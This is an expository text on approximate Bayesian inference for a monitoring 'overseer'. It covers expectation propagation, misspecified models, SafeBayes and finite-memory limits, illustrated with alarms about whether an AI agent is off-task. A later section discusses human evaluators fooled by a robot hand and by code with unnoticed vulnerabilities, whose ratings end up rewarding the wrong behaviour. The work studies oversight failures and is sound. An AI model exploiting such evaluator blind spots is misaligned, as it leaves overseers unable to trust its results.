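EP relies on another way to describe an ADF update. In ADF, the overseer multiplies its belief by the exact likelihood of the evidence and then projects the result. Dividing the projected belief by the belief before the update gives a simpler function, called the approximate term for that piece of evidence. Multiplying the old belief by this term gives the projected belief directly. In the alarm example, the term is a pair of factors, one for the odds of A and one for the odds of B.

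ADF multiplies these terms together and forgets them. An EP overseer keeps them, so that its stored belief is always

q(s) ∝ p₀(s) · t₁(s) · t₂(s) · … · tₙ(s)

where p₀ is the starting belief and tᵢ is the approximate term for the i-th piece of evidence. All the terms start at 1, which means that they have no effect. The overseer then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a piece of evidence i and divide tᵢ out of the stored belief. The result, called the cavity belief, reflects everything except that piece.
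2. Multiply the cavity belief by the exact likelihood of evidence i.
3. Project the result onto the belief family, minimising D(p‖q) as in ADF.
4. Divide the projected belief by the cavity belief and store the quotient as the new tᵢ.
5. Move to another piece of evidence, and stop when the terms no longer change.

On the first pass, each term being divided out is still 1, so the division changes nothing and the cavity belief contains only the evidence already processed. The first pass is therefore exactly ADF. From the second pass on, the cavity belief also contains evidence that arrived after the item being revisited.

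### Ten alarms revisited

After ten alarms, ADF has raised the odds of A and of B to 8.2 each. To revise the first alarm's factor, the overseer divides both odds by 5, leaving odds of 1.63, or a probability of 0.62. This is the approximate belief based on the other nine alarms. Conditioning on the first alarm again and projecting raises the odds to 2.47. The first alarm's factor has fallen from 5 to 1.51 because a faulty log is now a likely explanation for that alarm.

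By the end of the second pass, the probability of A has fallen from 0.891 to 0.820. Three more passes bring it to 0.776, 0.753 and 0.746, and it then settles at 0.751. At that point every alarm has the same factor f, which solves

f = 1 + 8/(1 + f⁹)

The solution is about 1.39. For n alarms, the exponent 9 becomes n − 1.

| Alarms in a row | Exact probability of A | ADF | EP, treating A and B alike |
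|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.565 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.523 | 0.679 | 0.570 |
| 5 | 0.526 | 0.792 | 0.651 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.891 | 0.751 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.989 | 0.947 |

EP happens to give exactly the right probability after two alarms. After that, its estimate drifts upward like ADF's, but more slowly, so going back over the evidence doesn't stop the error from growing.

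The Pythagorean identity splits the error into a part that revision can remove and a part that it can't. After ten alarms, the nearest factored belief gives each fact its exact probability of 0.526, but it is still 0.52 nats from the exact posterior because a factored belief can't represent "one or the other". ADF's error is 1.36 nats, so 0.84 nats of it was avoidable. EP's error is 0.75 nats, so it removes about 70% of the avoidable part.

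Revision helps most when later evidence distinguishes between the explanations. Suppose the log proves faulty after the ten alarms. An ADF overseer keeps the probability of A at 0.891. An EP overseer goes over the alarms again, now with the log certainly faulty in every cavity belief. Each alarm is then equally likely whatever the agent is doing, so its factor for A returns to 1 and the probability of A returns to the exact value, 0.100. If the log proves sound instead, each factor becomes 9 and the probability of A is again exact, so under EP the check has the same effect whether it comes before or after the alarms.

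EP can be less accurate than ADF even when its answer doesn't depend on the order of the evidence. In the exact posterior, one alarm and one silence cancel, leaving A with a probability of 0.100. EP gives 0.139 in either order, while ADF gives 0.083 or 0.099, depending on the order. When the overseer revises its term for the alarm, the silence has made a faulty log look very unlikely, so the alarm multiplies the odds of A by 7.7. When it revises its term for the silence, the alarm has made a faulty log look quite likely, so the silence divides the odds by only 5.3. The two factors don't cancel because neither approximate term can represent the correlation that the exact cancellation depends on.

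### The clutter experiments

Minka tested EP on the problem of locating a target among clutter. The true position was 2, and the starting belief was a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 100. Half the readings came from the target, with variance 1, and the other half were clutter with mean 0 and variance 10. The overseer knew these proportions.

ADF is sensitive to order here because it weights each reading by comparing it with the current estimate. Its error rises when similar readings come together, especially when they are sorted by size, because the overseer becomes too confident about one region before it sees readings elsewhere.

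Minka compared EP with two other methods that fit a Gaussian and with two sampling methods, using 20 readings in one run and 200 in another. Laplace's method places a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior, and variational Bayes minimises D(q‖p) using extra variables for the source of each reading. He plotted the error in the posterior mean, and in the estimated probability of the data, against the number of arithmetic operations. ADF, which makes a single pass, was less accurate than Laplace's method and variational Bayes, but EP's further passes made the estimates more accurate than both. EP typically needed four or five passes, so it took only a few times as much computation as ADF. Minka reported typical runs rather than averages over many, so the results don't measure how often EP is more accurate.

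Minka also reported an unusual run of 20 readings in which the exact posterior had three separate peaks. EP didn't converge. A restricted version did, but it described only one of the peaks, as did Laplace's method and variational Bayes. EP can fail to converge partly because an approximate term can have negative variance. This happens when a reading makes the overseer less certain, for instance because it might be either clutter or a sign that the estimate is wrong. If the overseer then removes a term with positive variance, the remaining terms may no longer form a valid distribution. The restricted version forced every variance to be positive, which in effect ignored some of the data.

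With enough readings, one pass may be all an overseer needs in this problem. Hjort and Titterington studied a single ADF pass over the clutter readings in *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (2026, written in 2010). They found that the amount each reading adds to the stored precision (one divided by the variance) approaches the correct value, which is the curvature of the reading's log-likelihood at the true position. The stored mean and variance therefore both become correct as readings accumulate. Variational Bayes adds as much precision as if the overseer knew which readings were clutter, so it stays overconfident however many readings arrive. Hjort and Titterington's argument isn't fully rigorous, but it suggests that the later passes in Minka's experiments mainly corrected errors that came from having a limited number of readings.

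### How accuracy improves with more evidence

Dehaene and Barthelmé (2016) proved in *Bounding errors of Expectation-Propagation* how fast EP's errors shrink for a single unknown quantity and n pieces of evidence. They compared EP with a Gaussian placed at the peak of the posterior.

| Error | EP | Gaussian at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | at most of order 1/n² | at most of order 1/n |
| Precision, relative to its size | at most of order 1/n | at most of order 1/n |
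| KL divergence beyond that of the best Gaussian | of order 1/n² | of order 1/n |

Ten times as much evidence therefore cuts the bound on EP's error in the mean by a factor of 100, and the bound for the other method by a factor of 10. The posterior's width shrinks only as 1/√n, so both errors soon become small compared with the overseer's real uncertainty.

The proof uses the fact that, once EP stops changing, the overseer can take the cavity belief for any piece, restore that piece's exact likelihood, and get the same mean and variance as the stored belief. These n conditions, one per piece, together allow only a very small error in the mean. The main remaining error is in the variance, and it comes from skewness in the posterior, which a Gaussian can't represent.

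Under the theory's strict conditions, the logarithm of each likelihood must curve downward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and its third to sixth derivatives must stay within fixed limits. Dehaene and Barthelmé acknowledge that such likelihoods are rare but expect similar bounds to hold more widely. The clutter likelihood breaks the first condition because its logarithm flattens out far from a reading. The theory doesn't cover the alarm example at all, because its unknowns are yes-or-no facts and the alarms never identify the answer.

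An earlier result covers many more models, including common ones such as logistic regression where the 2016 conditions fail, but it guarantees less. Dehaene and Barthelmé (2015) showed in *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit* that with a lot of evidence, EP behaves like Newton's method, a standard way to find the peak of a function by repeatedly fitting a parabola at the current estimate and moving to the parabola's top. If the evidence identifies the true value, at least one of EP's solutions converges to the exact posterior, but the result doesn't guarantee that an overseer will reach that solution.

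### When the passes don't settle

Minka proved that EP has at least one solution when the belief family is an exponential family and the likelihoods are bounded. There may be several, and an overseer that starts too far from any of them may never reach one. Like Newton's method, EP can take steps that are too long. Dehaene and Barthelmé built an example from a Gaussian starting belief and five identical likelihoods that look almost Gaussian when plotted but have fatter tails. EP had a good solution and converged to it within a few steps from nearby starting points. When it started further away, it alternated between two completely wrong beliefs.

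The ten alarms can produce the same behaviour if the overseer revises all ten terms at once, which is convenient on parallel hardware. If every term starts at 1, the first round gives each alarm a factor of 5, and the probabilities of A and B both jump to 0.999999. In the next round, the other nine alarms have already made both facts nearly certain, so each alarm's factor falls to almost exactly 1 and both probabilities drop back to 0.1. This cycle repeats forever. The usual remedy is damping, which moves each term only part of the way to its new value. If the overseer moves each factor halfway on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities settle at 0.751.

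However, that solution is fragile because EP has others. If the overseer is almost certain of A, it doesn't need a faulty log to explain the alarms, so each alarm multiplies the odds of B by almost exactly 1 and B stays at 0.1. With B at 0.1, each alarm multiplies the odds of A by 5, and ten alarms make A almost certain, which is the belief the overseer started with. By symmetry, there is also a solution in which the overseer is almost certain of B and A stays at 0.1.

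| Belief after ten alarms | Probability of A | Probability of B | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0 |
| Nearest factored belief | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.52 |
| ADF | 0.891 | 0.891 | 1.36 |
| EP, treating A and B alike | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.75 |
| EP, nearly certain of A | 0.999999 | 0.100 | 6.98 |

With four or more alarms, the even-handed solution is unstable. With ten, each pass multiplies a small difference between A and B by about seven, and damping only slows this growth. If A's probability had started at 0.11 instead of 0.10, its exact value after ten alarms would be 0.553, but repeated passes would push the stored probability above 0.999999. In that case, the overseer would have done better to stop after the first pass.

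The lopsided belief is what exact updating would give if someone told the overseer that A was true. Dehaene and Barthelmé found a similar pattern when they used EP to locate the centres of two overlapping clusters from 20 readings. The cluster labels were interchangeable, so the posterior had two matching peaks. EP had three solutions, one for each peak and one that covered both. Each single-peak solution had the correct mean and variance for its own half of the posterior. The solution EP reached depended on where it started. Dehaene and Barthelmé also showed that any peak narrow enough and far enough from the others has its own solution, even if it contains almost none of the probability.

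An overseer can at least check for this problem by running EP from several starting points. If the runs disagree, the belief family probably can't represent the real uncertainty. In the alarm example, a later check of the log would also let the overseer recover from either lopsided solution, because the next pass would recompute every factor from the exact evidence.

In some problems, researchers can rule out multiple solutions. When the belief is fully factored, EP is the same as loopy belief propagation, which passes messages between neighbouring variables in a network to summarise what each implies about the other. *On the Convergence of Belief Propagation for Multipath Data Association* (2026) studies this method for target tracking, where the overseer must work out which readings came from which object and by which path. It proves that the updates converge to a single solution from any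 starting point. No such theorem can hold for the ten-alarm example, which has at least three solutions. Even when the updates converge to a single solution, it can be inaccurate, as in the example of an alarm followed by a silence.

Recent users of EP take precautions against bad starts. Ng, Yu and Bondell (2025), in *Expectation-propagation for Bayesian empirical likelihood inference*, apply it to a form of Bayesian updating that doesn't assume a particular distribution for the data. The exact posterior in their problem is zero outside an irregular region. A Gaussian always extends beyond that region, which makes D(q‖p) infinite but leaves D(p‖q) finite, so EP is a natural choice. They begin with a few rounds of a simpler approximation to find a good starting point, and they damp the early updates, which tend to be noisy. In their experiments, EP gave a better balance of computing time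 and accuracy than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or variational Bayes. They also proved that the approximation and the exact posterior agree in the limit of infinite data.

Ng and colleagues point out that EP generally doesn't find the belief with the smallest D(p‖q), although that is its apparent aim. The ten alarms show the same gap. EP instead solves a looser problem in which the pieces have to agree with each other but not with the exact posterior. *Expectation Propagation-Based Signal Detection for Highly Correlated MIMO Systems* (2025) shows this for a wireless receiver that works on overlapping blocks of a signal. Whenever the algorithm's estimates stop changing, those from the blocks and from the overlaps all agree, and they correspond to a stationary point of a relaxed version of the KL divergence. An overseer can check whether the approximate terms agree with each other, but not whether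 they agree with the exact posterior.

### The memory that revision needs

The main advantage of ADF is that an overseer can discard each piece of evidence after using it. An EP overseer gives this up, because it needs to keep one approximate term per piece of evidence. For a Gaussian belief about a single unknown, it stores 2n numbers after n readings, while ADF stores two. *Approximate Bayesian inference for cumulative probit regression models* (2025), which uses EP to analyse answers in ordered categories, keeps a Gaussian term for each of n observations and one more for the starting belief.

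The overseer also has to keep the evidence itself, because step 2 uses the exact likelihood and the approximate term can't replace it. After ten alarms, the stored factors record how much each alarm once counted for and against A and B, but not that an alarm wouldn't count against A if the log were faulty. So an overseer that kept the factors but deleted the alarms could not repair its belief after the log check.

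Some versions of EP store fewer terms. The averaged EP of Dehaene and Barthelmé replaces the n separate terms with a single average one, so the number stored no longer grows with n. To form a cavity belief, the overseer removes one average share of the evidence instead of the particular piece it is about to revise. In the large-data limit, averaged EP is as accurate as full EP. It suits evidence whose pieces all contribute about equally, as ten identical alarms do. It would suit a log check among a thousand routine readings much less well, because the average share is very different from what the check contributes. *Stochastic Expectation Propagation* (2015) introduces a close variant and describes a compromise in which the overseer keeps one term for each group of data points. Both methods still reread the data, much as a language model might reread a full history instead of relying on a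 summary.

### Passing information backwards

So far the hidden state has been static. When it changes, each time step has its own hidden state, and later evidence can alter the belief about an earlier one. *Expectation propagation for approximate inference in dynamic Bayesian networks* (Heskes and Zoeter, 2013; first published in 2002) extends EP to this case. The overseer's belief about time t is the product of two messages:

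qₜ(s) ∝ αₜ(s) · βₜ(s)

The forward message αₜ summarises the evidence up to time t, and the backward message βₜ summarises the evidence after t. To update αₜ, the overseer multiplies together αₜ₋₁, the transition formula, the likelihood of the evidence at time t, and the current βₜ. It then sums over the earlier state, projects the result and divides by βₜ. The backward update works the same way in the other direction. Every backward message starts at 1, so the first forward pass is assumed-density filtering (ADF).

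Heskes and Zoeter project the whole belief, including later evidence, before computing the message. If the overseer instead projected the forward message on its own, it would preserve the features that mattered given the past alone. Without any projection, the forward and backward messages wouldn't interfere with each other, and one pass in each direction would give exact beliefs.

Ordinary smoothing also sends information backwards, but it can't improve the overseer's current belief. In the sports rating systems that Duffield and colleagues describe, smoothing starts from the latest belief about a player's skill and works back through the stored beliefs from earlier matches. It needs the transition formula but not the match results, because the stored beliefs already include them. This takes little computation and gives a better estimate of how good a player was last year, but it leaves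 the current estimate unchanged. With EP, the backward messages change how the overseer projects on the next forward pass, so the current belief can improve as well.

Heskes and Zoeter tested the method on simulated systems that switch at random between two, three or four modes of behaviour, each linear with Gaussian noise. The exact belief needs a number of Gaussians that grows exponentially with time, but the stored belief has only one per mode. In most cases, the error fell to an acceptable level after the first forward pass, fell a little further after the backward pass, and stopped changing after one or two more rounds.

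In a few cases the beliefs cycled, in one example returning to the same values every eight rounds. Damping by half fixed almost all of these cases. In one, even very small steps failed, and Heskes and Zoeter had to use a slower algorithm with two nested loops. It minimises the Bethe free energy, whose stationary points are the solutions of EP. The inner loop solves an easier problem with a single optimum, and the outer loop updates that problem so that the free energy never rises from one round to the next.

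Researchers disagreed about whether forcing convergence is worthwhile. Minka had found that when EP fails to converge, the belief family is usually a poor match for the exact posterior, and he advised reconsidering the family first. Heskes and Zoeter found that in almost every system, including those that needed damping or the slower algorithm, the converged beliefs were closer to the exact ones than the beliefs after a single forward pass. The difficult systems tended to have larger errors, as Minka's advice implies, but their errors overlapped considerably with those of the other systems. Failure to converge is therefore a useful warning sign for an overseer, but it doesn't prove that the answer will be bad.

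These tests used sequences of only three to five time steps, so they are weak evidence about monitors that run for months. Each full pass takes more computation as the record grows. If the hidden state soon stops depending on its past, the overseer could revise only a recent window, because errors from before the window have mostly faded. If the facts are static, limiting revision to a window is unsafe, because a log check after a year of alarms changes the meaning of the first alarm as much as the last.

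## What if the truth lies outside every model the overseer can hold?

Revisiting old evidence can bring a stored belief closer to the exact posterior. This helps only if the exact posterior is worth approaching, and it may not be when none of the overseer's hypotheses is true, as in the earlier case where a network outage sets off the alarm.

Suppose the outage sets off the alarm in 60% of readings, while the agent stays on task and its log is sound. The overseer's model allows only alarm rates of 10% and 90%, so each alarm multiplies the odds that something is wrong by 9, and each silence divides them by 9. After 30 alarms and 20 silences, those odds have risen by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The exact posterior probability that the agent is off-task is then 0.526.

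Checking the log now makes the overseer more confident in a false conclusion. The log is sound, so the overseer concludes that the agent must be at fault, at odds of about 390 million to 1. An ADF overseer that had lost the correlation between the two facts would ignore the check and be less certain that the agent was at fault.

### The nearest hypothesis wins

The overseer settles on the 90% rate because, in KL divergence, 90% is nearer than 10% to the true rate of 60%. Let g be the true distribution of the readings, and let p₁ and p₂ be the distributions that two hypotheses predict. Each reading y adds ln[p₁(y)/p₂(y)] to the log odds of the first hypothesis against the second. If the readings are independent, the average of these changes approaches

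Σ_y g(y) · ln[p₁(y)/p₂(y)] = D(g‖p₂) − D(g‖p₁)

The odds in favour of the nearer hypothesis therefore grow exponentially. Here the 90% rate is 0.31 nats from the truth and the 10% rate is 0.75 nats away, so the log odds rise by about 0.44 per reading.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version: under certain conditions, the belief ends up confined to the hypotheses nearest the truth among those the starting belief did not rule out. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters. Even the nearest hypothesis can describe the system very poorly, and further evidence only makes the overseer more certain of it. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data reduces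 the influence of a bad starting belief but generally does not correct a wrong model.

The truth is the first argument of this divergence, so learning with false hypotheses amounts to projecting the truth onto them, in the same direction that ADF projects beliefs. That direction heavily penalises assigning low probabilities to things that happen, so a few odd readings can decide the outcome. Suppose an overseer fits a bell curve of fixed width to readings that are close to 0, except for the 1% that are sensor glitches with a value of 1,000. The nearest curve is centred at 10, where there may be no readings.

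### A tie between false hypotheses

Two hypotheses can be equally near the truth, and Berk gave an example in which the belief never settles. A coin shows how this can happen. The coin is fair, but the overseer allows only two possibilities, that it lands heads 1/4 of the time or 3/4 of the time, and starts with equal belief in each. Both are 0.144 nats from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds of the 3/4 hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so

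log odds = (heads − tails) · ln 3

The log odds between the two hypotheses follow a random walk whose typical (root-mean-square) size after n tosses is √n · ln 3. After 100 tosses that is about 11, or odds of 3¹⁰ (nearly 60,000) to 1 for a false hypothesis. In 8% of these runs the heads and tails balance exactly and the odds are even, but in 62% the overseer gives one of the two hypotheses a probability above 99%. After 10,000 tosses, the typical odds are 3¹⁰⁰ to 1.

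The log odds also keep returning to zero, as random walks of this kind do, although the average wait is infinite. At almost any late moment the overseer is nearly certain of one hypothesis, but it will eventually become just as certain of the other.

Before the first toss, the overseer gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is exactly right. After 100 tosses its forecast is usually close to 1/4 or 3/4, so the evidence has made its forecasts worse. An overseer that never updated its beliefs would have kept the correct forecast. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that, in Berk's setting, departing from Bayes' rule may benefit even a lone learner whose hypotheses could all be false.

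Exact ties are rare, and *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which the belief settles on a single point even when no model is correct. But a near-tie can look like a tie for a long time. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the 3/4 hypothesis would eventually win, but its expected lead would take about 2,500 tosses to match the typical random swing. Adding a better hypothesis helps much more than waiting. With the fair coin, if the overseer also allowed a 40% chance of heads, the belief would settle on that hypothesis and the forecast would end up within 0.1 of the truth.

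### Regression with the wrong noise

Grünwald and van Ommen found trouble in a much more ordinary problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter journal version 2017). They tested Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of inputs plus noise. The method had to learn how many of 50 or 100 candidate inputs to use, when only the first four mattered.

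The model was wrong only in assuming that the noise was equally large everywhere. For about half the data points, picked by a simulated coin toss, the inputs and output were exactly zero, with no noise. The other points had twice the average noise variance. One available hypothesis had the right four weights and the right average noise. It was the nearest to the truth and also had the lowest squared error in prediction.

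Bayes' rule was very slow to find that hypothesis. The belief moved to models with many irrelevant inputs, which predicted badly and gave error estimates that were too low. It recovered at very large sample sizes, but needed much more data with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. This suggests that it might never recover with an unlimited number of inputs, though the experiments don't prove it. When the noise was the same everywhere, Bayes' rule did very well and the extra inputs did no harm. The noiseless points caused the failure even though they lay exactly on the correct line.

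These results don't contradict the theorems, which describe the limit of infinite data and, for rich models, need stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is correct. Grünwald and van Ommen trace the problem to mixtures. An even mix of the two wrong coin hypotheses gives the correct probabilities for a fair coin, although each one alone loses 0.144 nats per toss. In the regression problem, a belief spread over many complex models can similarly earn a better logarithmic score than the nearest single hypothesis. The belief then doesn't concentrate on that hypothesis, and its predictions are worse when measured by squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that an overseer concerned only with the logarithmic score has no reason to abandon Bayes' rule.

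### Learning more slowly

Their remedy is to give the evidence less weight. The overseer raises each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

new belief ∝ starting belief × likelihood^η

A learning rate η of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 means the overseer learns nothing. SafeBayes chooses η from the data. For each candidate rate, the overseer goes through the record in order and computes its belief before each outcome. It then computes each hypothesis's penalty on that outcome, averages the penalties using the belief as weights, and adds the average to a running total. SafeBayes picks the rate with the lowest total. Penalizing the averaged forecast instead tends to favor a rate near 1, because a mixture can have a low penalty even when the hypotheses in it have high ones.

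In the regression tests, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data with the wrong noise model as with the right one, which is roughly what one would expect when half the points carry little information. With the right noise model, it did only slightly worse than Bayes' rule. An earlier theorem by Grünwald guarantees that a version of the method converges on the nearest hypothesis, but the theorem requires a limit on how strongly any observation can favour one hypothesis over another, and it applies to the average of all the beliefs so far.

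Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose a particularly nasty example, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. In the coin example, lowering η only delays the extreme odds. With η = 0.1, the typical odds after 100 tosses are 3 to 1 instead of nearly 60,000 to 1, but they reach nearly 60,000 to 1 after 10,000 tosses. If one of the two hypotheses had been true, the overseer would also have needed ten times as many tosses to recognise it. SafeBayes can't find a better rate here, because both hypotheses have the same average penalty.

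Jewson reviews later methods that instead choose the learning rate to correct overconfidence. Suppose an overseer estimates an average from readings whose noise has a standard deviation of 2, but assumes it is 1. Its 95% intervals will contain the true average only about 67% of the time, however many readings it collects. A learning rate of 1/4 corrects this exactly. But if the overseer's model has the right noise level for a second quantity, the same rate makes the intervals for that quantity twice as wide as they should be. In general, a single rate can't correct the uncertainty about every unknown.

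Changing the rate also leaves the same hypothesis nearest to the truth. Other methods change where the belief settles by replacing the logarithmic penalty with one less sensitive to outliers. With a suitable penalty, the sensor glitches would have much less influence on where the overseer places its bell curve. Jewson notes that a better model would remove many of these problems, but that even very complex models can be misspecified.

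### A wrong model of how the system changes

In a changing system, a wrong transition formula introduces a new error at every predict step, much as projection does after every update. *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (González, Akyıldız and colleagues, 2026) works out when these errors stay bounded. It compares two overseers who update without projecting. Both have the correct formula for the readings, but only one has the correct transition formula.

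They measure error in total variation. Let ε be the most that the wrong transition formula can add in one step when both overseers start from the same belief. Let k be the largest share of an existing difference that can survive the true predict step. In a finite system, k is one minus the mixing rate. Let d be the share of the remaining difference that the next reading removes on average. The expected error aₜ then satisfies

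aₜ ≤ (1 − d) · (k · aₜ₋₁ + ε)

If no reading increases the error on average, and k · (1 − d) never exceeds some C below 1, the long-run error is at most

ε / (1 − C)

This bound has the same form as Boyen and Koller's bound for a correct model, with the model error in place of the projection error. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if C + ε is below 1. If the overseer keeps improving its transition formula so that the errors it adds have a finite sum, the two beliefs eventually agree under somewhat stronger conditions.

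The condition on the readings is a real restriction. Conditioning can't increase KL divergence on average, but it can increase total variation, which the general bound allows to double. In an example from González and colleagues, the correct predicted belief is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the next reading has noise of variance 1. The other overseer's belief has mean −2 and a variance that differs from row to row.

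| Overseer's variance | Average change in total variation after one reading |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.004 |
| 0.25 | −0.017 |
| 0.50 | −0.068 |
| 1.00 | −0.162 |
| 2.00 | −0.262 |

When an overseer is very sure of a wrong value, a new reading barely changes its belief. The exact belief narrows around a different value, so the two beliefs overlap less. For one-dimensional Gaussians, González and colleagues prove that a reading never increases the expected error if the overseer's variance is at least as large as the correct one, however wrong its mean is. With a smaller variance, the expected error can rise or fall, so overstating uncertainty is safer than understating it. But the result doesn't guarantee that readings reduce the error. On an unbounded line, the predict step may remove none of the error, and then the readings have to remove enough to keep C below 1.

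The same argument covers an overseer that also projects. If its readings meet the same conditions and each projection adds at most e in total variation, the bound becomes (ε + e)/(1 − C). When the transition formula is the larger source of error, adding memory to reduce e helps little. With ε = 0.02 and e = 0.001, eliminating projection lowers the bound by only 5%.

None of this helps with the network outage, because there the formula for the readings is wrong. Even-Dar and colleagues' bound allows for small errors in that formula, but a change in the alarm rate from 10% to 60% is large.

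### Learning from an evaluator who is mistaken

The mistaken overseer may also be a person whose ratings train an AI system. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for one grasping it, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting such a rating according to what the evaluator believed had happened. The approval then counts as evidence that the evaluator values grasping.

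They describe behaviour by a list of features, each present to some degree, and assume that a person's values are a weighted sum:

- rating = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature)
- true worth = Σ (actual strength of feature) × (value of feature)

One of their examples concerns computer code, where the features include validity and security vulnerabilities. Suppose the evaluator values validity at +2 and a vulnerability at −5. If the evaluator misses a vulnerability in a valid block, they rate the block +2, although its true value is −3. A developer who knows what the evaluator believed can infer that validity is worth +2. But if the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any block, the ratings contain no information about its value, and a training signal that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings equally well. If the evaluator then notices a vulnerability in another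 valid block and rates that block −3, the developer can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5. The developer can now assign the first block its correct value, even though the evaluator still misjudges it.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no such ambiguity. This holds if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believes they have seen.

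In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré relax that requirement to "belief model covering". One model covers another if, for every set of values that the second allows, the first has a set that gives all behaviour the same worth and all observations the same ratings. This holds if a single linear formula translates the covering model's features into the evaluator's, both for what actually happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. If the covering model is also complete, any values in it that reproduce the ratings give the correct worth of all behaviour. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet, because a broader model covers more possibilities but may leave more ambiguity.

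Covering requires the developer's model to be broad enough to include the truth about the evaluator, so it doesn't make a false model safe to use. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate covering to future work. They suggest building the covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model, since other researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns there. Reproducing the evaluator's mistakes is the hard part. A capable AI model might detect the vulnerability that the person missed, and the translation would then misstate the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the AI model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version, but they haven't tested either idea and call this the most speculative part of the proposal. Even if the proposal worked, the ratings would generally carry no information about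 a kind of fault that the evaluator never recognises.

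## What is the best an overseer with limited memory can do?

More memory would not help an overseer whose model is wrong. An overseer with a correct model can still store an inaccurate belief, either because it has too little memory or because it uses that memory badly. Researchers know the lowest error that any rule can reach on one simple problem, so they can tell the two causes apart there.

### A floor that no rule can beat

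Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, consider an overseer that has to decide between two hypotheses about a static fact. Independent readings arrive forever. The overseer's whole memory is a number from 1 to m, its memory state. After each reading it moves to a new memory state by a fixed rule, which may involve chance, and each memory state comes with a guess. With unlimited memory, the long-run error rate would be zero. With m memory states and equal starting probabilities, it can't fall below

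1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

Here γ is the largest likelihood ratio that a single reading can have, divided by the smallest.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for a head and 1/1.5 for a tail, so γ is 2.25. With two memory states, the overseer can do no better than guess from the latest toss, which gives an error of 0.40. The lowest possible error falls to 0.165 with five states and 0.025 with ten.

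Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, outline the proof. For each memory state, take the share of time the overseer spends there under one hypothesis, divided by the share under the other, and order the states by this ratio. In the long run, the overseer must cross any point in this order upward as often as downward, under both hypotheses. Since no reading favours either hypothesis by more than the extreme likelihood ratios, the crossings can balance only if neighbouring ratios differ by a factor of at most γ. From one end to the other, the ratio can therefore grow by at most γ^(m−1). If α and β are the error rates under the two hypotheses, it follows that

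α/(1 − α) · β/(1 − β) ≥ 1/γ^(m−1)

Setting α equal to β gives the bound.

If one coin is nine times as likely as the other at the start, Hellman and Cover's general formula implies that an overseer with two or three memory states should ignore the tosses and always guess the more likely coin. A fourth state lowers the error only from 0.100 to 0.099.

The error falls very fast as bits are added, because each bit doubles the number of memory states. Ten bits give 1,024 states, which makes the bound about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for the 60–40 coins. If the coins land heads 50.1% and 49.9% of the time, ten bits leave an error of 1.6%. For a single yes-or-no question, then, limited memory matters only if the memory is tiny or each reading gives almost no information.

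### How much of the error comes from projection

An ADF overseer with five memory states might store odds of 4/9, 2/3, 1, 3/2 or 9/4. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and moves the overseer up one state. A head in the top state would raise the odds to 27/8, but the nearest odds the overseer can store are 9/4, so it stays in that state. The overseer is therefore a counter that stops at both ends.

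| Memory states | Lowest possible error | Error of the counter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

With five memory states, limited memory accounts for 0.165 of the counter's error and the update rule for the other 0.11. With 16 states, almost all of the error comes from the update rule, and the counter does only as well as the best nine-state rule. An overseer that used its 16 states to record the last four tosses would do far worse, with an error of 0.35.

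In Hellman and Cover's improved scheme, an overseer in an end state moves only with a small probability δ when a toss points the other way. The aim is for the overseer to spend most of its time in the end states, because its guesses are most reliable there.

| δ, with five memory states | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 1 (the plain counter) | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.186 |
| 0.01 | 0.167 |
| Approaching 0 | approaching 0.165 |
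| Exactly 0, starting in the middle | 0.308 |

If δ is exactly zero, the overseer can never leave the first end it reaches, so a few misleading tosses early on can trap it at the wrong end permanently. This is why rules for this problem can get arbitrarily close to the bound but never reach it. A small positive δ improves accuracy but makes the overseer slower to correct itself. An overseer that starts at the wrong end needs about 12 tosses on average to reach the right one with the plain counter, and about 410 with δ at 0.01.

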